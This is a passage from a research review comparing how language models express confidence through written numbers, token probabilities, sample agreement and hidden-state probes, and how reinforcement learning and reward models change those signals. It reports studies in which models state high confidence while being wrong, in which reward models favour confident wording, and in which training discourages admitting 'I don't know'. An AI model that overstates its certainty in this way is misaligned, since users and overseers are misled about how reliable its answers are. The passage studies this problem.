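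Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. But the 38% measures how well the hidden state predicts the model's rating, not how well it predicts correctness. Token probabilities identified right answers slightly better than the ratings did, so some of the additional information may have little to do with correctness. For instance, a familiar topic could raise the rating of a wrong answer.

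The main pattern also appeared with a 0–100 scale, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-weight model that reasons before it answers, patching and swapping at the newline worked, but noising had no effect. Information about confidence was spread through the reasoning and strongest at its end, so the model could probably retrieve it from there.

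A follow-up suggests that a model's stated confidence leaves out some of the information in its internal state at the newline. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found that this state helped predict whether a model would detect its own mistake, even after they accounted for the model's stated confidence. The state also predicted which mistakes the model could correct, while the stated confidence did not.

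### A probe that detects a wrong step

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (*The Knowing-Saying Gap*, 2026) studied a case in which stated confidence seems not to reflect something obvious in the hidden states. They gave arithmetic problems with two to four steps to models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for instance by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. The models then continued from the wrong value.

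At its best layer, a probe distinguished altered from unaltered problems with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, and it still scored above 0.91 on kinds of error absent from its training data. Yet the four models that answered without extended reasoning never hedged in their text, in 258 attempts each. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the replies took only two values, one near each end of the scale, and high-confidence answers were wrong about as often as low-confidence ones. Goel and colleagues conclude that stated confidence works as a yes-or-no check on whether the output looks plausible, rather than as a graded report on the calculation. They do not give the two error rates, so it is hard to judge how similar they were.

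The same probe performed at about chance level when predicting whether the altered step would turn a correct final answer into a wrong one, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. It could detect from the hidden states that an earlier value was wrong, but not whether the error would change the final answer. Because a confidence score is supposed to describe the final answer, this experiment does not show that the models had the relevant information and failed to report it. Asking the models directly whether an earlier step contained a mistake would be a fairer test of whether they report the information they have.

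It is also unclear whether the models used the information the probe found. When the researchers had a model redo the suspect step, the probe flagged 32–39% of the problems instead of 96–100%, but accuracy did not improve accordingly. Goel and colleagues therefore claim only that the information can be decoded, not that it affects the answer.

### One direction for being right, another for sounding sure

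Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with actual chance of success in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They asked a model only to solve a problem in one prompt, and only how confident it was of solving it in a separate prompt. They trained one probe on the first prompt to predict how often the model would be right in 50 attempts, and another on the second to predict the confidence it would state.

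Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 (the same) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the two probes stayed below 0.04 at every layer. The researchers then removed ten directions related to accuracy from the hidden states, and the confidence probe kept 96–99% of its predictive power.

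Two quantities can be correlated even if their directions are at right angles. Height and weight are at right angles on a graph, yet taller people tend to be heavier. Miao and Ungar looked for the combinations of accuracy and confidence directions whose values were most strongly correlated. They found correlations of up to 0.40, and between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers. This is compatible with stated confidence containing some information about accuracy but leaving out much of it.

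Steering confirmed that the confidence direction affects what the model writes. On mathematics problems, steering lowered Mistral-7B's average stated confidence from 65% to 23%, or raised it to 99%. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose how far to steer each question, which reduced ECE from 0.351 to 0.033 in the same model. The written number can therefore express an accurate estimate, but here the estimate came from a probe trained on marked answers.

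The relationship also changed with the prompt. Using differences between average hidden states instead of probe weights, Miao and Ungar found a similarity of up to +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it asked for a confidence rating followed by a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging it. But they describe taking the hidden states from the last token of the prompt, before the model has solved anything. If so, the instruction to solve the problem would have caused the reversal, rather than the reasoning.

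### Different tasks, and one real disagreement

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies set different tasks. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, distinguishes confidence about a question from confidence about a finished answer, as P(IK) and P(True) do. Miao and Ungar asked for confidence about a question, and Kumaran and colleagues for confidence about an answer. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, written confidence, like the probes, was usually somewhat better after the answer, with the largest gains in mathematics. Goel and colleagues also asked about a finished answer, but compared the reply with a probe for an error in an earlier step.

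The findings can all be true, because a model can judge its answer before anyone asks it to, and that judgment can still be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, reads the work by Kumaran, by Miao and Ungar, and by others as evidence of a "readout failure", in which the model has the information but its stated confidence does not reflect it. In Cacioli's tests of Gemma 3 4B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a probe had 0.805. The readout-failure reading fits Miao and Ungar's results better than Kumaran's, which show that stated confidence does reflect a stored judgment but leave open how accurate that judgment was.

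The main disagreement is over whether the stored judgment counts as self-evaluation. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) replaced wrong answers that a model had given confidently, then asked for a confidence rating. For example, Qwen2.5-3B had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The researchers substituted the correct "politician", the equally wrong "priest" or the absurd "board game". They measured confidence as the gap between the average logits of high and low ratings.

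| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | −8.50 |
| Plausible wrong answer | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | −8.68 |

The model's confidence fell about as much when the truth was inserted as when nonsense was. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components behind the rating, mostly in the middle and late layers, respond to what the model said and largely not to whether it is true. However, they had selected the wrong answers for this test because inserting the truth sharply lowered the model's confidence, and had excluded cases in which it raised confidence. The test shows that the mechanism exists in a small model, but not how much of the model's stated confidence the mechanism explains.

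These results may reflect the same process. If a model compares an answer with its own beliefs, it will accept a wrong answer that matches a mistaken belief and reject the correct one. The model would be evaluating the answer, but it could not catch its most firmly held mistakes. Running the substitution test on an unselected set of answers from Gemma 3 27B would show how often this happens.

Other work questions whether the answer affects the rating at all. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) identify models' failure to consider their own answers as a main cause of overconfidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) hid growing portions of the reasoning from two models that process images and text. Their confidence fell slightly as the hidden portion grew to 75%, then rose again when all of it was hidden. In Gemma, by contrast, confidence collapsed when the researchers corrupted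 the answer by replacing it with a string of averaged vectors. Because that string is not a real answer, the collapse does not show that Gemma can tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Does this amount to introspection?

Everything a model writes has an internal cause, so having one is not enough to make a report introspective. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the philosophical idea of privileged access. People can tell that they are hungry without observing their own behavior, while others have to infer it from outward signs. A model's report would meet this standard if it depended on internal information that an outside observer could not get. One earlier experiment appeared to show a model identifying its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. A different model could identify the temperature equally well from the same text, so the report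 did not require privileged access.

The interventions on Gemma show that its confidence ratings depend on a hidden state formed before the request. This is good evidence that the number isn't only a habit of speech, but another model may still be able to infer the same information by reading the question and answer. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) suggests that a model's ability often matters more than whether it is judging its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were right.

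Some evidence suggests that hidden states contain private information. Ashuach and colleagues found no advantage for a model's own states on standard tests, but then looked at questions that one model got right and another got wrong. On these, probes on a model's own states had a small but consistent advantage of about 5% for factual questions, and none for mathematics. The advantage grew from the early and middle layers onward, as one would expect if it came from the model retrieving its own memories. The experiment did not test whether this information reaches the model's words.

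At least for short factual answers, the evidence suggests that a model assesses its answer without being asked and draws on that assessment when it states its confidence. Stated confidence is therefore a self-evaluation in a limited sense. The evidence does not yet show that the number reflects privileged knowledge, meaning knowledge that another model could not get from the same question and answer. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process is introspection in any stronger sense. Researchers could test for privileged knowledge directly by showing a second model the same questions and answers, then checking whether the first model's stated confidence predicts its own mistakes better than the second model's judgment does.

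## Which channel is most faithful when all report on the same answers?

Most studies of confidence test one channel on their own questions, so it is hard to compare a probe in one paper with written percentages in another. If every channel reflected the same internal estimate, their scores would rise and fall together on the same answers. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The six sets of questions covered facts about well-known subjects, facts about obscure ones, factual questions written to be difficult, school arithmetic, and easier and harder competition mathematics. Each model was given 500 questions from each set, for a total of 15,000.

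The researchers fixed five hypotheses and their pass marks in advance, so they could not choose a favorable test afterwards. None of the five passed in full. On the test questions, raw stated confidence and the probe's score were nearly unrelated (rank correlation 0.086).

### Three formats for the same question

Each model stated its confidence in three formats. It gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and decided whether to answer or pass. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. Ghosh and colleagues required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between formats before treating stated confidence as a stable property of the model.

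| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

Of the 15,000 numbers the models wrote, 13,121 were 90 or above. Under the scoring rule, a model with probability p of being right gains p − 2(1 − p) points on average by answering, so it should answer whenever p is above two-thirds. At 90% the expected gain is 0.7 points. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had written 90 or more.

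The correlation is low partly because the scores hardly vary, which prevents a strong correlation with anything. The result shows that the number carried little information, but it is weaker evidence on whether the formats drew on conflicting estimates. Cacioli describes the same crowding above 90% in other models with 3 to 9 billion weights. Prompt wording also affects newer systems. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a warning against overconfidence lowered calibration error and spread out the scores in all ten models.

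### The best-calibrated channel was the worst at sorting

Ghosh and colleagues had usable reports from all three channels for 842 test questions, which came from 10 of the 30 pairings. For the verbal report, they converted each of the five labels to a probability on a fixed scale, then recalibrated the probabilities for each pairing.

| Channel | ECE (15 bins) | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
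| Words | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sample agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Words had both the best ECE and the worst resolution because, like channel B in the ten-answer example, they stayed near the overall success rate, here 28%. In nine of the ten pairings, the recalibrated words never went above 0.50. Reporting 0.28 for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20. Compared with that constant report, resolution reduces the error by about 16% for words, 25% for the probe and 31% for sample agreement. Agreement's calibration penalty in the Brier score is only 0.008, much less than the 0.032 it gains over words in resolution. Its scores were probably less well calibrated because ten samples give coarse values that are often at the extremes.

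Recalibration also hid how overconfident the models had been. With 0.5 as the dividing line between low and high, 86 of the 842 questions combined low verbal confidence with high agreement, and only 9 showed the reverse. Those counts alone make the models look underconfident, but the same models wrote 90 or more for most questions when asked for a number. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the imbalance largely to the dividing line.

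The registered prediction was not about sample agreement's advantage in resolution, but that agreement would have the best ECE, followed by the probe and then words. On the full test data, the three ECEs were between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to separate. The study also covers only one family of small models and used 500 questions per pairing instead of the planned 2,000.

The probe was also at a disadvantage. It was trained to predict, from the prompt alone, whether ten sampled answers would differ in meaning more than was typical for that model and question set. Its training labels did not record whether the answers were right, so it could hardly have been expected to do better than sample agreement itself.

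### Is the probe reading the question?

The main objection to the probe comes from a control in the same study. Ghosh and colleagues trained a second classifier on only the words of the question, ignoring their order and giving more weight to rare words. They compared it with each probe at the earliest layer where the probe reached an AUROC of 0.65 and still reached it at the next depth tested. The word classifier outperformed the probe in 12 of the 24 pairings with a valid probe, and tied in one more. Nine of those 12 were among the 11 factual pairings. For obscure facts in the 7-billion-weight chat model, the word classifier scored 0.788 and the probe 0.697.

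A probe on an early layer may therefore detect that a question mentions an obscure person or uses the vocabulary of a hard topic. But this objection applies mainly to the early layers. At its best layer, the probe outperformed the word classifier in all 24 pairings, by an average of about 0.07 on facts and 0.15 on reasoning. Picking the best of 21 layers favors the probe somewhat, and a stronger text classifier might close more of the gap.

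*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trains a baseline on features such as the question's year, topic, length and keywords, and reports that most probing studies leave out such a control. Without it, a probe can score well by picking up on those features alone. If a test mixes easy questions with questions about events after the model's training data ends, a probe that detects "2025" in the prompt will appear to identify wrong answers.

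*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, across different questions, token probabilities combined with question features predicted correctness about as well as hidden states did (AUROC 0.681 against 0.683). It then controlled for question difficulty by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. On 73 such pairs, token probabilities and question features picked the right answer 52% of the time, and adding hidden states raised this to 69%. The improvement may come from timing, because in a second set of 237 pairs the right answer stated its conclusion later than the wrong one 78% of the time, and a probe could have relied on that difference.

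Stated confidence has the same weakness. Kim and Kang gave models either the reference answer or another model's wrong answer to the same question, and asked for the probability that it was correct. The reference answer got a higher probability in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and a lower one in 22%. Counting ties as half, stated confidence favored the right answer 55% of the time, compared with an AUROC of 0.70 when models rated their own answers to different questions. Stated confidence, like probes, may therefore depend largely on the question rather than the answer being judged.

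### Forecasts scored by a probe and by the model

A probe trained directly on correctness avoids the handicap in the Qwen2.5 comparison. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested such a probe, described earlier, on an 8-billion-weight model that answered 302 questions about news events ten times each. The probe ranked the forecasts about as well as the model's written probability did, but had about half the ECE (0.044 against 0.093).

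The probe's ranking may again depend mostly on the question. A probe that read only the prompt, before the model began reasoning, had an AUROC of about 0.76, as high as the final probe's, even though it had to give the same score to all ten forecasts for a question. The prompts included news articles, and the model was right 86–94% of the time when the articles contained the answer, compared with 26–33% when they did not. A probe could therefore predict success fairly well just by detecting whether the answer was in the prompt.

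The probe kept its lead in calibration on two other sets of questions, one about sports and one drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage. On the Al Jazeera questions its ECE rose to 0.140, against 0.178 for the written probability. Two larger models showed a bigger gap:

| Model | ECE, probe | ECE, words | AUROC, probe | AUROC, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
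| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

Some of the reasoning texts that the probes read already contained a draft of the answer or a stated probability. After the researchers removed those cases, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, but it shrank to 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, a lead that could be due to chance.

The calibration results favor the probe partly because it was trained on thousands of marked forecasts, while the researchers did not recalibrate the models' written probabilities. In a test on competition mathematics, they did recalibrate the written confidence of a Qwen3-8B model whose training had included a calibration reward. The recalibrated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe still ranked answers best, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for token probabilities, the strongest alternative. When marked examples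 are available for both channels, it is fairer to compare how well they rank answers than how well calibrated they are.

### How much of the probe's information is already in the logits?

Ghosh and colleagues did not test token probabilities, but *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared hidden states, logits and written answers on 1,200 logic problems. The task in each problem was to judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half contained one change, usually a reversal of meaning.

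Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" to every problem, so it got exactly half of them right. A probe on its hidden states still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures absent from the probe's training. The information also reached the model's output logits, which the probe result alone would not show. Subtracting the "NO" logit from the "YES" logit separated the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, without any training. The difference was generally larger for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for every problem, so the model always answered "YES".

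Moving the threshold from zero to a better value raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly by shifting all the logit differences down until they centered on zero.

| Stage | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Logit difference, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

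The probe's advantage over the logits almost disappeared in the larger models, falling from 0.076 to 0.008. The written answer remained unreliable because the 8-billion-weight model wrote neither "YES" nor "NO" in 113 cases. Reading its logits with a fitted threshold gave 94.2% accuracy.

These problems are artificial, and the models judged conclusions supplied to them rather than their own answers. Part of the signal also came simply from how plausible the conclusions were, since a probe on the smallest model still reached 0.817 without the premises.

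When the models wrote their own conclusions, however, ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, matched or outperformed the probes. For the 4-billion-weight model, these features had an AUROC of 0.947 under strict marking, against 0.818 for hidden states, because most wrong answers were easily recognizable fragments. In that setting, a probe needs to be compared with the text as well as the logits before it can count as evidence of hidden knowledge.

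### Cases in which words do better

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), the best-known result in favor of words, found that models trained on human feedback could state probabilities that were better calibrated than estimates of their token probabilities obtained by sampling. That result concerns calibration, and Kim and Kang later showed that which channel does better in such a comparison can depend on the prompt used to read the token probability.

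*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined 554 placement decisions that GPT-4.1 made in a task with images. The decisions were correct 53% of the time, while the average token probability was 0.973 and the average stated confidence was 0.547. Stated confidence was therefore much better calibrated (ECE of 0.152 against 0.442), but the two channels were almost equally good at ranking correct decisions above incorrect ones (AUROCs of 0.648 and 0.644). Dividing the logits by a fitted constant of 16.5 lowered the ECE of the token probabilities to 0.157, nearly matching stated confidence.

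In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.812 on questions about tables, while its P(True) was at chance (0.507). Rescaling can't explain this difference. Gemini was the only one of five models whose stated confidence was much better than guessing, and P(True) improved the ranking for other models. The study suggests that evaluating the answer in a second step interfered with Gemini's first judgment, but it did not establish the cause.

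*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four signals more broadly, across 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Each model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. The probability of the chosen letter was the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples, then hedges such as "probably", which the researchers converted to probabilities using people's ratings. Written percentages were the worst calibrated. For the four methods combined, calibration was best in English, and part of that advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

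The methods used different prompts, so the models did not always give the same answers. The prompt also affected the logits. When it included five examples of hedged answers, the ECE of the letter's probability rose from 0.11 to 0.28.

When questions had no answer options, verbal hedges did slightly better than token probabilities, but both channels failed. In a test of five chat models with 8 to 12 billion weights, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.490 for hedges and 0.537 for the mean token probability. Both hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.564 for hedges and 0.554 for token probabilities. The mean over a free answer includes filler words that are likely whatever the facts are, unlike the probability of a single answer letter, which measures the choice itself.

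Terranova and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning generally improved the ranking from logits and sampling but worsened their calibration, while it improved the calibration of words. This fits the 2023 result that words were better calibrated in models trained this way.

### Photographs too dark to recognize

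Channels can also fail together. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two models with about 2 billion weights on identifying food in 100 photographs, with four options for each. The test repeated the photographs with blur, compression, glare, tilt, lower resolution and darkness, at three strengths each. Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 throughout. It was still 0.87 for the darkest photographs, where the model's accuracy fell to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing.

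The prompt contained a worked example with the line "Confidence: 85", which may have led the model to give similar numbers, a possibility Ferdous acknowledges. The second model, SmolVLM, rarely stated any confidence.

Qwen2-VL's token probabilities identified mistakes much better than its verbal reports in most conditions. On the original photographs, the AUROC was 0.92 for token probabilities and 0.49 for verbal reports, but this headline comparison is weak evidence because the model got only one of 100 answers wrong. The seven altered conditions with 5 to 13 mistakes each are better evidence. Token probabilities did better in all seven, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.97, compared with 0.50 to 0.88 for verbal reports.

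In the darkest photographs this advantage disappeared. The AUROC of the token probabilities fell to 0.62, no better than that of the words. The average token probability dropped by only 0.057, while accuracy dropped by 0.77. Calibrating the words on normal photographs reduced their ECE from 0.090 to 0.002 on normal photographs but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 on dark ones. Ferdous recommends checking an image's brightness before the model receives it, since neither channel gives a warning.

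### Larger models

Stated confidence is a very weak signal of correctness in small models, but not in the strongest ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested written confidence on up to 600 questions per model. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76.0% correctly and had a Brier score of 0.103. Always reporting 76% would have scored 0.182, so the model's stated confidence clearly separated many right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 0.103, against 0.143 for always reporting its own accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.247 for always reporting its accuracy.

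Whether a model can state useful confidence also depends on the task. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested four models with 8 to 27 billion weights, each trained to describe another model's hidden states. Of five methods for measuring confidence, having the model write a number had the lowest AUROC and the highest ECE for all four models, while a forced choice between options gave the best ranking.

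Outside researchers mostly cannot compare words, logits and probes on the same answers from the strongest models, which would settle the matter for those models. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developers cannot get token probabilities from any Claude model, and Google stopped supplying them starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro.

### Removing a piece of evidence

All these comparisons score channels by whether the answer was right, which is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. The forecasting study also tested faithfulness more directly, by removing one news article at a time from the prompt and measuring how much the written probability, the probe's score and the reasoning text changed.

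Of 1,303 removals, 460 moved the written probability by more than 0.05. In 107 of those, the reasoning text changed no more than expected by chance, but the probe's score still moved by 0.065 on average, and in the same direction as the written probability 78.5% of the time. Over all 1,792 tests, which included some with a misleading article added, the size of the probe's shift had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the shift in the written probability. For the removals, the correlation between changes in the reasoning text and in the written probability was 0.215.

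Some of the shifts may be noise, because each written probability was an average over only three runs. The test gives good reason to trust a probe over the model's written explanation for identifying evidence that influenced a forecast. It doesn't show that the probe is more faithful than the written number, because the researchers used that number to judge the probe. To rank those two, researchers would have to change the hidden state directly while keeping the prompt fixed, then measure how closely each report follows the change.

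## Which channels does reinforcement learning corrupt most easily?

The comparisons so far took each model as it was. Reinforcement learning changes the model, and it can change what a channel reports even when nobody intended that. Much depends on how the reward treats the report. A reward can ignore the report and count only whether the answer is right. It can favor reports that look good to a judge, such as confident wording. Developers can also compute the reward from the channel itself, for example from a probe's score. Each kind of reward reaches the channels by a different path:

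| Reward | Words | Token probabilities and sample agreement | Probe or separate head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the report | Through shared weights, and by chance | Directly, because training works by changing these probabilities | Through shared weights |
| Favors good-looking reports | Directly, because the judge reads the words | Directly, because training works by changing these probabilities | Through shared weights |
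| Comes from the channel itself | Directly, if the reward uses the words | Directly, if the reward uses these scores | Directly, if the reward uses the probe or head |

### A reward that counts only right answers

Fan and colleagues point out that standard GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same credit. If an attempt contains a right answer and then "95% sure", training makes the "95" more likely along with the solution. On average, though, the push toward confidence cancels out. Suppose that after a certain right answer the model writes "95" nine times in ten and "60" once in ten. Each "95" makes "95" slightly more likely, and each "60" makes "95" less likely by nine times as much, because rare choices produce larger updates.

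The remaining factor is chance. A rare numeral may not come up at all in a group of attempts, so a run can drift toward or away from a value. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models seldom sample low values early in training. The results from Fan and colleagues look like drift. Across three runs on mathematics with a correctness-only reward, the AUROC of written confidence had a standard deviation of 0.062, compared with 0.009 and 0.012 for two methods that also reward accurate confidence.

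The same reward acts directly on words that replace an answer, such as "I don't know". Most benchmarks give that reply the same zero as a wrong answer, so a blind guess is always the better choice. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) credits this point to Kalai and colleagues. If one of eight GRPO attempts is a correct guess and the rest fail, the guess scores about +2.6 and an honest "I don't know" scores about −0.4, so training makes the admission less likely.

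Token probabilities have no such protection from the reward, because training works by changing them. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that a correctness reward drives a model to put all its probability on a single solution. Their proof supports a weaker conclusion, because the model earns the same reward however it divides its probability among correct solutions. The more serious problem is that a model can remain certain on unfamiliar questions, where its favored answer may be wrong.

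### Did calibration get worse or better?

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, rewarding only correctness. The model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Ma and colleagues do not say which kind of confidence they tracked, but it was probably token probability, because the overconfidence errors they report with it (0.312 before training and 0.362 after) match the token-probability results in their main comparison.

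The average confidences are hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy and ECE. Ma and colleagues describe the test as AIME 2024, a mathematics competition on which the trained model got 42.5% right. At that accuracy, a mean confidence of 0.98 would require an ECE of at least 0.555, but they report 0.370 for token probabilities and 0.515 for words. The averages are therefore better evidence that confidence rose than of how much it rose.

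The main comparison covers five sets of problems and measures both channels before and after training:

| Channel | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Words, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Words, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

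The overconfidence error counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. Under the published formula it could never be larger than ECE, but some of the reported values are, so Ma and colleagues probably averaged over only the answers in the overconfident bins. That would explain how the overconfidence error rose for token probabilities while ECE fell.

ECE fell in both channels, mainly because the model became more accurate. This is clearest in the correctness-only runs by Fan and colleagues, where the ECE of written confidence on mathematics fell from 0.472 to 0.199 while accuracy rose from 0.439 to 0.706. A model that wrote 0.91 after every answer would have had almost exactly the same ECE, 0.471 before training and 0.204 after it. Models trained on code and tested on mathematics had an accuracy of 0.564, so the same constant would give an ECE of 0.346. The measured value was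 0.335.

The two studies are compatible, because a model's ECE can fall while its confidence rises or stays the same, as long as its accuracy rises faster. In the runs by Fan and colleagues, average written confidence seems to have stayed about the same. In those by Ma and colleagues, accuracy rose by about 0.11 in each channel but ECE fell by only 0.063, which suggests that average confidence rose by about 0.05.

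A lower ECE of this kind doesn't help much on hard problems. On AIME 2025, the models that Fan and colleagues trained got 45% right and still had an ECE of 0.396. Written confidence can also stay high even when the reward scores it for accuracy. In a few lightly tuned runs in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), it stayed at 0.91–0.93. On code, however, ECE fell by 0.236 while accuracy rose by only 0.126, so written confidence probably fell, although the three runs varied widely.

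The studies do disagree about how training affects ranking. In Ma and colleagues' study, the AUROC of written confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532, with a drop on all five sets of problems, but in Fan and colleagues' study it rose from 0.644 to 0.775. Both started from Qwen3-8B and used the same collection of training problems, but their prompts differed. Ma and colleagues didn't ask for confidence during GRPO training, so any change in the written numbers had to come through the shared weights. Fan and colleagues had the model list what could be wrong with its solution before it wrote a number, apparently during training as well as testing. Listing possible errors may have helped the model use what it had learned about its mistakes, but neither study tested the effect of this step separately.

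### Agreement among repeated answers

Sample agreement depends on the same probabilities that training changes. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured it in models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights on four sets of questions, using the share of a model's answers that had the most common meaning as its confidence. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned models were not.

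The proposed explanation starts from the original training objective, which penalizes a model more the less probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose a base model gives 70% of its probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from those answers would reduce the penalty, so training tends to correct the mismatch. This works only if the model can estimate early on how likely it is to end up with a given answer. A reward for correctness provides no comparable correction, because it is highest when the model always gives the right answer and does not penalize excess certainty separately from mistakes.

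Base models, which have had no reinforcement learning, also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step. The theory predicts this, since a model usually cannot tell in advance what answer a long chain of reasoning will reach. Reasoning models typically undergo reinforcement learning and also reason step by step, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### An algorithm that pushes probabilities to the extremes

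The training algorithm can also cause overconfidence, even when the reward is sound. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict partly random outcomes and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. On average, a model earns the most under this reward by giving its honest probability. GRPO still produced extreme predictions, because it divides each attempt's score by the spread of scores within its group.

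Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and the model makes two attempts, predicting 0.6 and 0.8. The 0.8 prediction scores 0.29 higher than the other when the event happens and 0.69 lower when it doesn't. Over many trials these differences nearly balance, since 0.7 × 0.29 is about the same as 0.3 × 0.69. But after GRPO divides by the spread, the better attempt gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap between them. The 0.8 prediction then gets +1 seven times in ten and −1 three times in ten, so training favors it. Training likewise favors 0.9 over 0.8, so the model's predictions keep rising.

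Bereket and Leskovec saw this in a simulation with 20 categories of questions, each with its own true rate. GRPO ended at the highest available probability for categories with a rate above one half, and at the lowest for the others. The ECE was 0.239, and it fell to 0.002 when they removed the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disturbing a gene would strongly affect a cell, using real laboratory results:

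| Algorithm | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |

PPO and RLOO, two other reinforcement learning algorithms, do not divide by the group's spread. Accuracy hardly differed because it depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls, so a developer watching accuracy alone would have missed the problem. This bias requires a reward that depends on the stated probability, so it cannot explain the rise in confidence that Ma and colleagues found when the reward depended only on correctness.

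### When confident wording earns a higher reward

Many developers also train models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then favors responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident wording, training will increase such wording whether or not the confidence is justified.

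Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models prefer responses with higher stated confidence. They added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy of a response and from 0 to 3 to another copy. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected that response in favor of a different one.

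To see what this preference does in training, they used PPO on Llama3-8B in two ways. One version never asked the model for its confidence. The other asked in a quarter of the single-turn prompts and scored the whole reply, including the confidence, with an ordinary reward model. These are the results for direct answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
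|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
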